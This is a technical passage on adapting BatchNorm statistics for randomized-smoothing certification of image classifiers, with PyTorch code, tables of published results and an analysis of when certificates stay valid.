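Adaptation requires no labels, because the BatchNorm layers only compute means and variances. On CIFAR-10, Nandy and colleagues got nearly the same certified accuracy adapting on training images as on test images.

Their printed algorithm gives the noise as N(0, σI), which would mean a standard deviation of 0.71 at σ = 0.5. This must be a slip for N(0, σ²I), which they use to define g.

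In PyTorch, the adaptation can look like this, where `model` includes the pixel normalisation and `clean_batches` contains images scaled from 0 to 1:

```python
model.eval()
for layer in model.modules():
    if isinstance(layer, torch.nn.modules.batchnorm._BatchNorm):
        layer.reset_running_stats()
        layer.momentum = None
        layer.train()

with torch.no_grad():
    for x in clean_batches:
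        model(x + sigma * torch.randn_like(x))

model.eval()
```

The code switches only the BatchNorm layers to training mode. Calling `model.train()` would also turn on dropout, which randomly sets values to zero, so the new statistics would describe a different network from the one in use.

Each noise level σ needs its own BatchNorm statistics, but these are small. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 BatchNorm channels, so one set of means and variances contains about 53,000 numbers, compared with about 25 million weights. One network can therefore be used at several noise levels by storing a small file of statistics for each.

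### How much weight to give the new statistics

One can also mix the new statistics with the old ones. With μ_T and v_T for the mean and variance from training, and μ_t and v_t for those from the adaptation set, the mixture is

μ = ρμ_t + (1 − ρ)μ_T

v = ρv_t + (1 − ρ)v_T

The weight ρ runs from 0, which keeps the training statistics, to 1, which discards them. (The formula that Nandy and colleagues print mixes standard deviations instead of variances. The two versions agree at 0 and 1.)

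Mixing makes sense when images are scarce, because statistics from a few images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues set ρ = n/(N + n), where n is the number of new images and N is the number of images the training statistics count for. They recommend an N between 8 and 128 when n is below 32. With N = 16, adapting to a single image reduced their ResNet-50's errors on corrupted images, even though that image had a weight of only 1/17.

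Certification seldom has this problem, because the user knows the noise distribution exactly and can add such noise to as many clean images as needed. ρ = 1 is therefore the natural choice for a network trained on clean images. If the network was trained at the same σ as in certification, its stored statistics already describe noisy images and need little correction.

Nandy and colleagues tested several values of ρ on four adversarially trained networks, using noise at σ = 0.5 and batches of 512 test images. Two of the networks were trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel (ℓ∞), and the other two against attacks that limited the ℓ2 norm of the change. The table shows their accuracy (%) on single noisy copies, next to the standard deviation that the formula gives for the channel with ‖w‖² = 16.

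| ρ | Standard deviation in the example | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 21.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 20.6 | 36.6 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 62.4 | 64.9 |

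Accuracy levels off well before ρ reaches 1. The example suggests that this happens because the noisy variance is much larger than the clean one, so even half of it dominates the mixture and brings the standard deviation most of the way back to 1. Users therefore do not need to tune ρ finely, but a value near 0.1 ruins accuracy.

### How many images to use

With ρ = 1, the same networks gave these accuracies (%) for different batch sizes, again at σ = 0.5:

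| Images | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| 16 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 60.2 | 62.3 |
| 32 | 37.1 | 37.6 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| 64 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| 128 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| 256 | 44.4 | 46.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| 512 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 62.4 | 64.9 |

Nandy and colleagues say the ImageNet results start to converge at 64 images, but going from 64 to 512 still adds three to four points. On CIFAR-10, 64 images are nearly enough. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, which may be why its statistics need a larger sample.

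Both tests normalised each batch of test images with that batch's own statistics, but certification needs statistics fixed in advance from other images. To check whether this matters, Nado and colleagues stored the statistics from the first batch of 500 images with a given corruption and reused them for all later batches. Performance fell only slightly. The figures for large batches should therefore also hold for a network with fixed statistics, but those for batches of 8 or 16 images may not.

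Nandy and colleagues do not state how many images they used to re-estimate the statistics for their certified results. A few thousand images drawn from all classes are a sensible default. Computation is no reason to use fewer, since running 10,000 images through the network once takes about a tenth of the computation for a single certificate with 100,100 noisy copies.

### What goes wrong and how it shows

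Most faults can be found by running fresh noisy images through the frozen network and recording the output of each BatchNorm layer before it applies γ and β. Every channel should have a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation close to 1. In the example, a standard deviation of 1.89 would mean that the new statistics had a weight of only 0.1.

This particular error is easy to make, because 0.1 is the default in PyTorch. The library calls the setting momentum, and after k batches the total weight of the new statistics is

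ρ = 1 − (1 − momentum)^k

At the default momentum, ρ is 0.1 after one batch, 0.65 after ten, and 0.99 after 44. Nandy and colleagues' printed algorithm specifies ρ = 1 but lists only a single pass in training mode, so anyone who copies it without changing the momentum may conclude that adaptation hardly works. A sign of this problem is that accuracy under noise keeps rising when the same images go through the network again.

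Setting the momentum to `None` makes PyTorch take a simple average over batches, but the average also counts the batches from training. Nandy and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes over the data in batches of 128, or about 78,000 batches. Twenty more batches would have a combined weight of about 0.03%, so adaptation would seem to do nothing. Calling `reset_running_stats()` before adapting sets the count back to zero. A momentum of 1 also works, but only with a single large batch, because each new batch overwrites the statistics from the one before. If the last of several batches has only eight images, those eight determine all the statistics.

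Momentum values do not carry over between libraries. MindSpore's *Function Differences with torch.nn.BatchNorm2d* lists the MindSpore default as 0.9, because MindSpore defines momentum as the weight of the old value.

A large adaptation set can still be too uniform. If it contains only dogs, channels that respond to fur will have high means, and the network will subtract part of that response from every later image. Accuracy will then vary between classes more than it should. Adapting two copies of the network on separate random samples and comparing their accuracy shows whether the set is large enough, but it doesn't show whether the set is too uniform, because both samples would have the same problem.

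Using one σ for adaptation and another for certification can be just as harmful as not adapting. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, an earlier workshop paper, give figures for an ImageNet network trained with noise at σ = 0.5, whose stored statistics therefore fit that level:

| Noise level at test time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
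|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics from training at σ = 0.5 | 22.0% | 32.8% | 60.9% | 0.9% |
| Statistics re-estimated at the test level | 62.7% | 62.3% | 59.5% | 51.4% |

Both rows use the same weights, so the outdated statistics account for most of the collapse in accuracy away from σ = 0.5. Accuracy suffers most when the statistics come from weaker noise than the network receives during evaluation. Adding the adaptation noise on the wrong pixel scale causes the same mismatch.

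Some networks have no stored statistics to adapt. Layer normalization, which most vision transformers use, and group normalization compute their mean and variance from the current input alone, both in training and at test time. Deployment software often merges BatchNorm layers into the neighbouring filters, which also leaves nothing to update. Counting the BatchNorm layers first helps catch these cases, because the adaptation code runs without an error and leaves the outputs unchanged.

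A BatchNorm layer created in PyTorch with `track_running_stats=False` causes a more serious problem because it keeps no running statistics and uses those of the current batch even in evaluation mode. The certificate is then as invalid as one computed in training mode. The symptom is that an input's label or scores change with the other images in the batch.

### Where the idea came from

Adaptive batch normalization began as a method for using a network on images from a new source. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed that a network's weights hold what it has learned about labels, while its BatchNorm statistics describe the source of the images. To test this, they recorded one layer's statistics for batches of 64 photographs, each batch from one of two collections with the same classes. A linear classifier identified a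 batch's collection from these statistics almost perfectly, for both shallow and deep layers.

Li and colleagues' method, AdaBN, replaces the training statistics with ones computed on the new images. On a standard set of office objects photographed in three ways, it raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. They also considered removing the correlations between channels, but this requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when a batch has fewer images than the layer has features. Although AdaBN only shifts and scales each channel, they argue that it can correct complicated changes in the images because it does this at every layer, with non-linear steps in between, so the combined effect is far from linear.

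A later method, AutoDIAL, mixes images from the old and new sources before normalisation. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the network learns the proportions during training. The weight ρ has a similar role, but the user sets it after training.

In 2020, several groups applied the idea to corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Networks are usually scored on it by mean corruption error, which measures their errors relative to those of an older network, AlexNet, so lower is better. Re-estimating the BatchNorm statistics reduced the score of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2 and improved all 25 pretrained networks in a public library. Networks of the same size with group normalization scored 72.4, between the two BatchNorm scores. Nado and colleagues reached 60.3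 with a ResNet-50, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reported large improvements.

The same studies found cases where new statistics do not help. Schneider and colleagues saw almost no change for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and for a larger version the score got worse by 1.6 points. Nado and colleagues also got worse results with a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones. On a newly collected ImageNet test set without artificial corruption, adaptation reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%, presumably because the old statistics still fitted the images.

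These failures may not carry over to certification, where the noise is usually heavier. Nandy and colleagues' clean-trained ResNet-50 scores 31.5% on the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, averaged over the five strengths, but almost 0% at σ = 0.5. Even a very large photograph collection probably contains few images that noisy. A user with a heavily pretrained BatchNorm network should therefore measure its accuracy under noise with both sets of statistics before choosing between them.

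Nandy and colleagues applied the method to randomized smoothing in 2021. Other work combines updated statistics with some training. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), a review, describes a method that gradually moves the mean and variance towards those of the new images while a penalty keeps the learned scale and shift consistent. *ConvLoRA and AdaBN based Domain Adaptation via Self-Training* (2024) re-estimates the statistics and trains small added components, with the rest of the network frozen.

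## What BatchNorm adaptation does to certified accuracy

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from Nandy, Saha and colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *Adversarially Trained Models with Test-Time Covariate Shift Adaptation*, compared several kinds of network before and after adaptation. Most of the certified accuracy figures below come from its last revision, in July 2022. Adaptation greatly improves adversarially trained networks and does little for clean-trained ones. The results for noise-trained networks are mixed and harder to interpret.

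### Networks and test conditions

The ImageNet networks are all ResNet-50s published by other groups. Two are from Cohen and colleagues, one clean-trained and one noise-trained at σ = 0.5. The other two are adversarially trained, one against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value (ℓ∞) and one against changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3. These limits are the networks' training bounds.

For CIFAR-10, Nandy and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18s: ten adversarially trained networks with different bounds, one trained on clean images, one trained with noise, and four SmoothAdv networks trained at σ = 0.5. For the adversarially trained networks, they used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images to decide when to stop training, which may make these networks look slightly better than they are.

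Certification used 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. The CIFAR-10 figures cover the whole test set, and the ImageNet figures cover 500 images, at most one per class.

The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable with those in other papers. For the same noise-trained network at σ = 0.5, Nandy and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 68.2% at radius 0 and 54.4% at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues, who tested every 100th validation image, report 57% and 46%. At radii 1.0 and 1.5, the two papers' figures are within two points of each other. Nandy and colleagues print the general radius formula, which would produce this pattern, and a different choice of test images may also contribute.

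### Accuracy on single noisy copies

Before any voting, one can measure how often f labels a single noisy copy correctly. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, adaptation raised this accuracy from 0.3% to 7.7% for the clean-trained network. It rose from 0.4% to 44.9% for the ℓ∞-trained network and from 0.9% to 47.3% for the ℓ2-trained one. (The running text of the paper swaps the 0.4% and the 0.9%, but its tables agree with each other.)

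The table gives accuracy (%) before and after adaptation at three noise levels:

| Network | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean-trained | 11.8 → 31.0 | 0.3 → 7.7 | 0.1 → 2.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ bound 4/255 | 3.9 → 53.4 | 0.4 → 44.9 | 0.2 → 33.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 bound 3 | 9.8 → 53.7 | 0.9 → 47.3 | 0.3 → 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-trained | 10.9 → 40.1 | 10.6 → 22.0 | 10.5 → 17.2 |
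| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ bound 8/255 | 40.2 → 74.2 | 16.1 → 62.4 | 12.2 → 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 bound 1 | 47.5 → 75.8 | 21.5 → 64.9 | 14.3 → 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 69.1 → 73.0 | 61.2 → 66.8 | 25.9 → 56.7 |

With their original BatchNorm statistics, the adversarially trained ImageNet networks perform very poorly as base classifiers. At σ = 0.25 they are less accurate than the clean-trained network. Adaptation improves their accuracy without changing the weights, so the weights must already have been able to handle noise, and the outdated statistics were lowering accuracy.

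Pictures of the loss gradient, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's error, are consistent with these results. Under heavy noise, the unadapted networks had large gradients even at background pixels, but after adaptation the gradients were concentrated on the object. The pictures cover only a few images, so they illustrate the effect but don't explain it.

The same difference between network types appears on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. In their workshop paper, Nandy and colleagues report that adaptation raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 49.0% for the clean-trained network and from 32.2% to 51.7% for the ℓ∞-trained one. The benefit varied with the type of corruption, and on images with defocus blur the clean-trained network's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 36.3%. On clean images without noise, adaptation lowered the accuracy of the three ImageNet networks by between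 0.8 and 2.0 points.

### What noisy accuracy implies for certificates

Accuracy on single noisy copies also limits certified accuracy. Let A be this accuracy, which is the average probability that f labels a noisy copy of a test image correctly. Under the two-label formula, an image counts at radius r only if its own probability is at least Φ(r/σ). Apart from rare false certificates, these images alone contribute at least CA(r) · Φ(r/σ) to the average, and so

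CA(r) ≤ A / Φ(r/σ)

At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, Φ(r/σ) is 0.841. The unadapted ℓ2-trained ImageNet network has A = 0.9%, so its certified accuracy at that radius is at most about 1.1%. The limit for the unadapted ℓ∞-trained network is 0.5%. After adaptation, the two networks have certified accuracies of 43.0% and 39.4% at the same radius. The limits are for the full test set and the certified accuracies are for 500 images, but sampling error cannot explain a gap this large.

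For the clean-trained network, the limit on certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 9.2% even after adaptation. A user can compute this limit from a single pass over noisy test images, before spending days on certification.

### Certified accuracy of adversarially trained networks

The closest direct comparison is on CIFAR-10, where two networks have certified results with both sets of statistics:

| CIFAR-10 network | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | ACR |
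|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 bound 3 | 18.4% → 37.4% | 0.367 → 0.721 |
| ℓ∞ bound 12/255 | 7.7% → 28.7% | 0.154 → 0.583 |

The paper reports the figures before and after adaptation in separate tables, and two details of this comparison are inferred. The first is that σ = 0.5 for the unadapted networks. The paper doesn't state their σ, but their certified accuracy drops to zero where it would be expected to for σ = 0.5, which allows a certified radius of at most 1.91. The second is the training bound of the second network, which is inferred from other results that appear in both tables.

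Gains of 19 and 21 points on 10,000 test images are too large to be due to chance. Before adaptation, the ℓ∞-trained network did worse than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The training bound matters a great deal. All the networks below are ResNet-18s certified on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, and the adversarially trained ones have adapted statistics:

| Network | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
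|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ bound 4/255 | 0.361 | 63.2% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| ℓ∞ bound 8/255 | 0.520 | 64.2% | 42.9% | 22.7% | 7.9% |
| ℓ∞ bound 16/255 | 0.599 | 53.8% | 42.5% | 30.6% | 18.5% |
| ℓ2 bound 0.5 | 0.386 | 63.8% | 33.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| ℓ2 bound 1.5 | 0.687 | 63.7% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 20.2% |
| ℓ2 bound 2.5 | 0.726 | 54.7% | 46.3% | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| Noise-trained | 0.494 | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
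| SmoothAdv, ε = 1 | 0.694 | 64.0% | 49.5% | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2 | 0.733 | 57.6% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 27.5% |

When the bound is too small (0.5 or 4/255), both networks certify fewer images than the noise-trained network at every radius from 0.25 up. A very large bound lowers accuracy at radius 0 and raises certified accuracy at large radii, much as a larger ε does for SmoothAdv.

The ℓ2 adversarially trained network with bound 1.5 was trained without Gaussian noise, yet its certified accuracy stays within 1.5 points of SmoothAdv's with ε = 1 at every radius up to 1.75. Salman and colleagues had found that ordinary adversarial training gave clearly worse certificates than SmoothAdv. The results of Nandy and colleagues suggest that outdated BatchNorm statistics can account for much of that difference.

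Adaptation saves compute only for a user who already has an adversarially trained network with BatchNorm, because adversarial training itself took ten attack steps per training image. That network should have been trained with early stopping. When Nandy and colleagues trained without it, certified accuracy was lower, especially at large radii.

On ImageNet, the adapted ℓ2-trained network does not match the noise-trained one overall. At σ = 0.5 the two compare as follows:

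| ImageNet network | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 bound 3, adapted | 0.711 | 50.2% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 30.8% | 27.0% |
| Noise-trained | 0.811 | 68.2% | 54.4% | 38.8% | 28.6% | 23.4% |

Nandy and colleagues point out that the adapted network has higher certified accuracy from radius 1.5 upward. At radius 1.75 it leads by 18 images out of 500, or about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. A paired comparison might give stronger evidence for the lead, but the totals alone are not enough to establish it.

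The workshop paper certifies the same ℓ2-trained network at three noise levels, with new statistics for each:

| Adapted and certified at | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 53.2% | 50.2% | 46.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 47.0% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 30.8% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.75 | 37.8% | 32.2% | 28.4% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 17.4% | 12.0% |

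The curves show the same trade-off as Cohen and colleagues' three separately trained networks, although the weights here stay the same. The ℓ∞-trained network follows the same pattern with lower certified accuracy, such as 9.4% at radius 2.0.

The workshop paper also reports that adaptation raised accuracy under attack on 2,000 ImageNet images, from 34.2% to 41.1% for the ℓ∞-trained network and from 35.4% to 37.0% for the ℓ2-trained one. This is weaker evidence, because some of the rise may have come from the attack being less effective. The statistics changed with every batch in that test, so the attack had to approximate the gradient by averaging over ten differently adapted copies of the network.

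### Results with a noise level chosen for each image

The best-known figures from this work are average certified radii (ACRs) of 1.102 on CIFAR-10 and 1.148 on ImageNet. Both come from ℓ2-trained networks with bound 3 and depend on a second technique, Auto-Noise, in addition to BatchNorm adaptation. At a fixed σ of 0.5, the same adapted networks have ACRs of 0.721 and 0.711, so Auto-Noise accounts for more than a third of each of the higher figures.

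Auto-Noise works as follows:

1. Take eight noise levels between 0.12 and 1.0, and adapt one copy of the network to each.
2. Certify the test image at each level with only 1,000 noisy copies.
3. Pick the level with the largest radius.
4. Certify the image again at that level with 100,000 copies.

The search adds 8,000 copies per image, which increases computation by 8%. Letting σ vary between images also affects the guarantee. According to Sun and colleagues, the guarantee holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region.

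Some of the Auto-Noise results are surprisingly high. Without adaptation, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network reaches 79.5% at radius 0. The same network correctly labels at most 69.1% of single noisy copies at any noise level in the earlier table, and reaches only 62.1% at radius 0 with σ fixed at 0.5. Choosing the most confident of eight answers might add a little accuracy, but it seems unlikely to add ten points or more.

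The results for the unadapted ℓ2-trained network with bound 0.5 are even stranger. Its certified accuracy is 10.2% at radius 1.5 and 9.1% at radius 2.25. A constant classifier would also have a flat curve near 10% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the network gives almost every image the same label under heavy noise. If so, Auto-Noise should often pick a high noise level and return that label, because its certified radius would be large. Accuracy at radius 0 would then be close to 10%, but the paper reports 71.6%.

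Both results would make sense if the selection had counted only noise levels at which the network's label was correct. The figures would then give the share of images that succeed at at least one of eight noise levels. No deployed classifier could achieve this, because it does not know the correct label. The printed rule does not use the correct label, so only the code could confirm this explanation. Until someone checks it, the Auto-Noise figures are poor evidence for the size of any effect, and conclusions should rest mainly on the fixed-σ figures.

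### Why noise-trained networks give mixed results

For noise-trained networks, the only certified results after adaptation use Auto-Noise. They do not isolate the effect of adaptation, because new statistics also change which noise level Auto-Noise picks. The SmoothAdv network in this table has ε = 2:

| Network | ACR | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise-trained | 0.880 → 1.095 | 58.8% → 64.4% | 42.8% → 47.8% | 2.6% → 20.2% |
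| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 0.821 → 0.695 | 60.2% → 57.2% | 36.0% → 31.2% | 7.0% → 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.965 → 0.908 | 52.5% → 51.3% | 43.5% → 41.1% | 21.9% → 18.5% |

One explanation is that the stored statistics of these networks already fit σ = 0.5, so adaptation should matter only at other noise levels. The ImageNet result is consistent with this. A radius of 2.0 cannot be certified at σ = 0.5, and the unadapted network fails almost completely at σ = 0.75. Adaptation makes the higher noise levels usable, and about half of the gain in ACR comes from radii above 2.0.

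It does not explain why certified accuracy fell at every radius on CIFAR-10. Adaptation improved accuracy on noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images at all three noise levels in the earlier table, and more than doubled it at σ = 0.75.

Chance is not a good explanation either. The ImageNet gain of 0.215 in ACR is about four standard errors, even though it was measured on only 500 images, and the CIFAR-10 losses were measured on the full test set.

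A third possibility is that the unadapted CIFAR-10 network collapses to a single class under heavy noise. It leads the adapted network by 4.7 to 5.9 points at every listed radius from 1.0 to 2.25. The lead would be this constant if the unadapted network certified about 5% of the test images, or half of one CIFAR-10 class, at very large radii. If it labeled most heavily noisy images "frog", many real frogs would get a correct certificate with a large radius. Adaptation would make the predictions depend on the image again, and the frog images would lose the certificates they had only because of the collapse.

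This would also explain why there is no such loss on ImageNet, where each class has at most one of the 500 test images. But this holds only if Auto-Noise ignored the wrong labels that a collapsed network gives to images from the other nine classes, as the oddities above suggest it did.

The two SmoothAdv curves, by contrast, start level at radius 0, differ by about 3 points between radii 1.5 and 2.25, and meet again near 3.0. They show no constant block of images, so a collapse is less likely. The unadapted network also certifies 21.9% of images at radius 2.0, which requires a noise level above the one it was trained on, so its original statistics evidently still work at that level. If so, re-estimation can only replace statistics that suit the weights with slightly different ones. The ACRs of the other three SmoothAdv networks also fell slightly, by 0.034 to 0.041.

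Certifying these networks at one fixed σ with both sets of BatchNorm statistics and reporting certified accuracy for each class would settle most of these questions. Nandy and colleagues do not report this test.

### Clean-trained networks

With Auto-Noise, adaptation raised the clean-trained network's ACR from 0.124 to 0.154 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.194 to 0.150 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 36.8% to 25.8% at radius 0.25 and was about 5% at radius 0.5 with or without adaptation. These figures have the same weaknesses as the other Auto-Noise results, but they are consistent with the low accuracy on noisy copies. Nandy and colleagues conclude that such networks can only be certified at very small radii.

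Adaptation therefore does not remove the need for robust training. In 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* still lists this need as one of two key limitations of randomized smoothing. Its plots show clean-trained networks far below noise-trained ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### What happens with other normalisation layers

BatchNorm can also undo robustness that a network has already learned. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a robust network once and then adapt it to new tasks with little computation. They pretrained a ResNet-152 on clean and noisy ImageNet images, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, with varying amounts of noise, then fine-tuned the whole network on only clean CIFAR-10 images.

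To see how much the normalisation layer matters, they replaced BatchNorm with three alternatives. Layer normalisation takes its mean and variance over all the channels of one image, group normalisation over a group of channels, and instance normalisation over a single channel. The rest of the network stayed the same. Certification used 100,000 noisy copies, and each certified figure is the best of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0:

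| Normalisation | Clean images | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 98.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Instance | 97.6% | 66.3% | 41.5% | 21.8% | 4.8% |
| Group | 98.3% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 28.8% | 8.3% |
| Layer | 98.0% | 71.4% | 49.0% | 25.4% | 17.7% |

All four networks are almost equally accurate on clean images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The curve behind the last two BatchNorm figures is flat at 8.3% from radius 0 to 1.0, so the network again appears to give nearly every noisy image the same label.

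Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in BatchNorm's statistics. BatchNorm normalises a clean image with statistics from a mixture of clean and noisy images in pretraining, but from clean images alone in fine-tuning. This shifts the features, so the weights have to change a lot to compensate, and the network loses its robustness. The other three layers normalise each image using only that image, so this shift doesn't occur. Qiu and colleagues recommend against using BatchNorm for this kind of transfer, and they use layer normalisation in their other experiments.

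Qiu and colleagues do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the stored statistics describe clean images after fine-tuning, while certification feeds the network noisy ones. This mismatch can ruin accuracy even if the weights have forgotten nothing, as it did in the adversarially trained networks. Qiu and colleagues do not report re-estimating the statistics under noise, so it is unknown how much of the drop from about 71% to 12% adaptation could recover. Testing this would only require passing noisy CIFAR-10 images through the fine-tuned network once to re-estimate the statistics, then running certification.

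Fine-tuning the weights can reduce robustness even without BatchNorm. Qiu and colleagues pretrained a network that used only layer normalisation, with noise at σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 21.6% after they fine-tuned the whole network on clean images, but 65.9% when they kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the last layer. So the changes in weights and in BatchNorm statistics may both lower certified accuracy in the BatchNorm network.

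The same study supports the finding that fresh statistics are not enough for clean-trained networks. Layer normalisation's statistics are never out of date, yet a layer-normalised network with clean pretraining and clean fine-tuning certified only 10.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, about as many as always predicting the same class would.

### Replications and later work

No one seems to have independently replicated the certified results of Nandy and colleagues, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure certified accuracy before and after BatchNorm adaptation. The large gain for adversarially trained networks is plausible because other groups have found that adapting the statistics helps on corrupted images, but the estimate of its size comes from one set of experiments.

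More recent work adapts other parts of the system. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier that works in several noisy steps, where an earlier step can decide which parts of the image to mask in a later one. Their certificates cover changes limited per pixel (ℓ∞). They report that ordinary accuracy rose by 1 to 15 points on benchmarks built from CIFAR-10 and from CelebA (face photographs), and that certified accuracy rose by up to 1.6 points on ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theory to a diffusion model that starts from pure noise and steers each step towards the test image. Both methods use information from the test image itself, whereas BatchNorm adaptation for certification uses only separate images.

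### When adaptation helps

| Base classifier | Effect of adaptation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Large gain | CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5: certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rises from 18.4% to 37.4% |
| Noise-trained, used at stronger noise than in training | Large gain in noisy accuracy; certified results conflict | Noisy accuracy at σ = 0.75 rises from 0.9% to 51.4% on ImageNet and from 25.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10 |
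| Noise-trained, used at its training noise level | Small change in either direction | Noisy accuracy at σ = 0.5 falls by 1.4 points on ImageNet and rises by 5.6 on CIFAR-10 |
| SmoothAdv | Slight harm | ACR falls by 0.034 to 0.057 in four CIFAR-10 networks, with σ chosen per image |
| Clean-trained | Too small a gain for useful certificates; possible harm at small radii | Noisy accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.3% to only 7.7% |
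| Pretrained on mixed noise, fine-tuned on clean images, with BatchNorm | Unknown | 12.3% certified at radius 0.25 without adaptation |
| Instance, group or layer normalisation without stored statistics | Not applicable | The layers compute new statistics for every input |

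## Keeping the certificate valid when the model is adapted

Adaptation can raise the reported certified accuracy but violate an assumption of the proof behind it. The theorem allows any f, but its proof compares how a single f labels noisy copies of x and of x + δ at the same noise level. The proof therefore applies only if the system uses the same f and σ at x and at every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

### Why frozen statistics meet the condition

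If we compute the BatchNorm statistics once, on an independent adaptation set, and then freeze them, the adapted network is a fixed function. The same function therefore classifies the noisy copies of x and of x + δ, and the votes are independent.

The failure probability also stays at or below α. CERTIFY fails at most one time in a thousand for every possible adaptation set, so the same limit holds on average over all of them. A badly chosen set makes f less accurate and usually shortens the radii, but it doesn't make false certificates more likely.

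If the test image was in the adaptation set, the certificate still holds for the frozen network. But it does not cover an attacker who altered the image before adaptation, because the altered image would have produced different BatchNorm statistics. This could happen in the method of Nandy and colleagues, which allows adaptation images from the test stream, but adapting on training images avoids the problem.

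The paper's printed algorithm takes the test image as an argument and adapts the network on every call, with fresh noise on the adaptation images. The network that certifies x therefore differs slightly from the one that later labels x + δ, so the certificate may not apply to the second network. Adapting once and storing the statistics in a file prevents this.

### Statistics from the batch being classified

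If the BatchNorm layers stay in training mode, the output for each image depends on the rest of its batch. Suppose the batch consists of m noisy copies of x. The proof fixes the region D that f labels A and calculates how much of the noise distribution around x + δ falls inside it. With batch statistics, D changes when x is shifted to x + δ, so the bound no longer applies. The Clopper-Pearson bound also fails. As *Position* sets out, the standard estimate averages one function over independent noisy copies. Here, the votes are not independent even though the copies are, because every vote depends on the same batch mean and variance.

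The possible error is large because averaging reduces the noise. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of norm 0.1 shifts a single copy by a fifth of a standard deviation. The average of 400 copies has noise of 0.5/√400 = 0.025 in that direction, so the same perturbation shifts it by four standard deviations. The output of a network that uses batch averages could therefore change in response to a perturbation that the noise was supposed to hide.

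One can still get a valid radius by treating the m copies as a single large input. The perturbation shifts every copy, so the total shift is √m · ‖δ‖, and the theorem gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / √m

With 400 copies in the batch, the radius of 1.145 from the earlier worked example falls to 0.057. Estimating p_A would also take a separate batch for each vote. Real networks may be far more robust than this, but this proof does not establish that. A batch of one is harmless because the statistics then depend only on the noisy copy, so f remains a fixed function.

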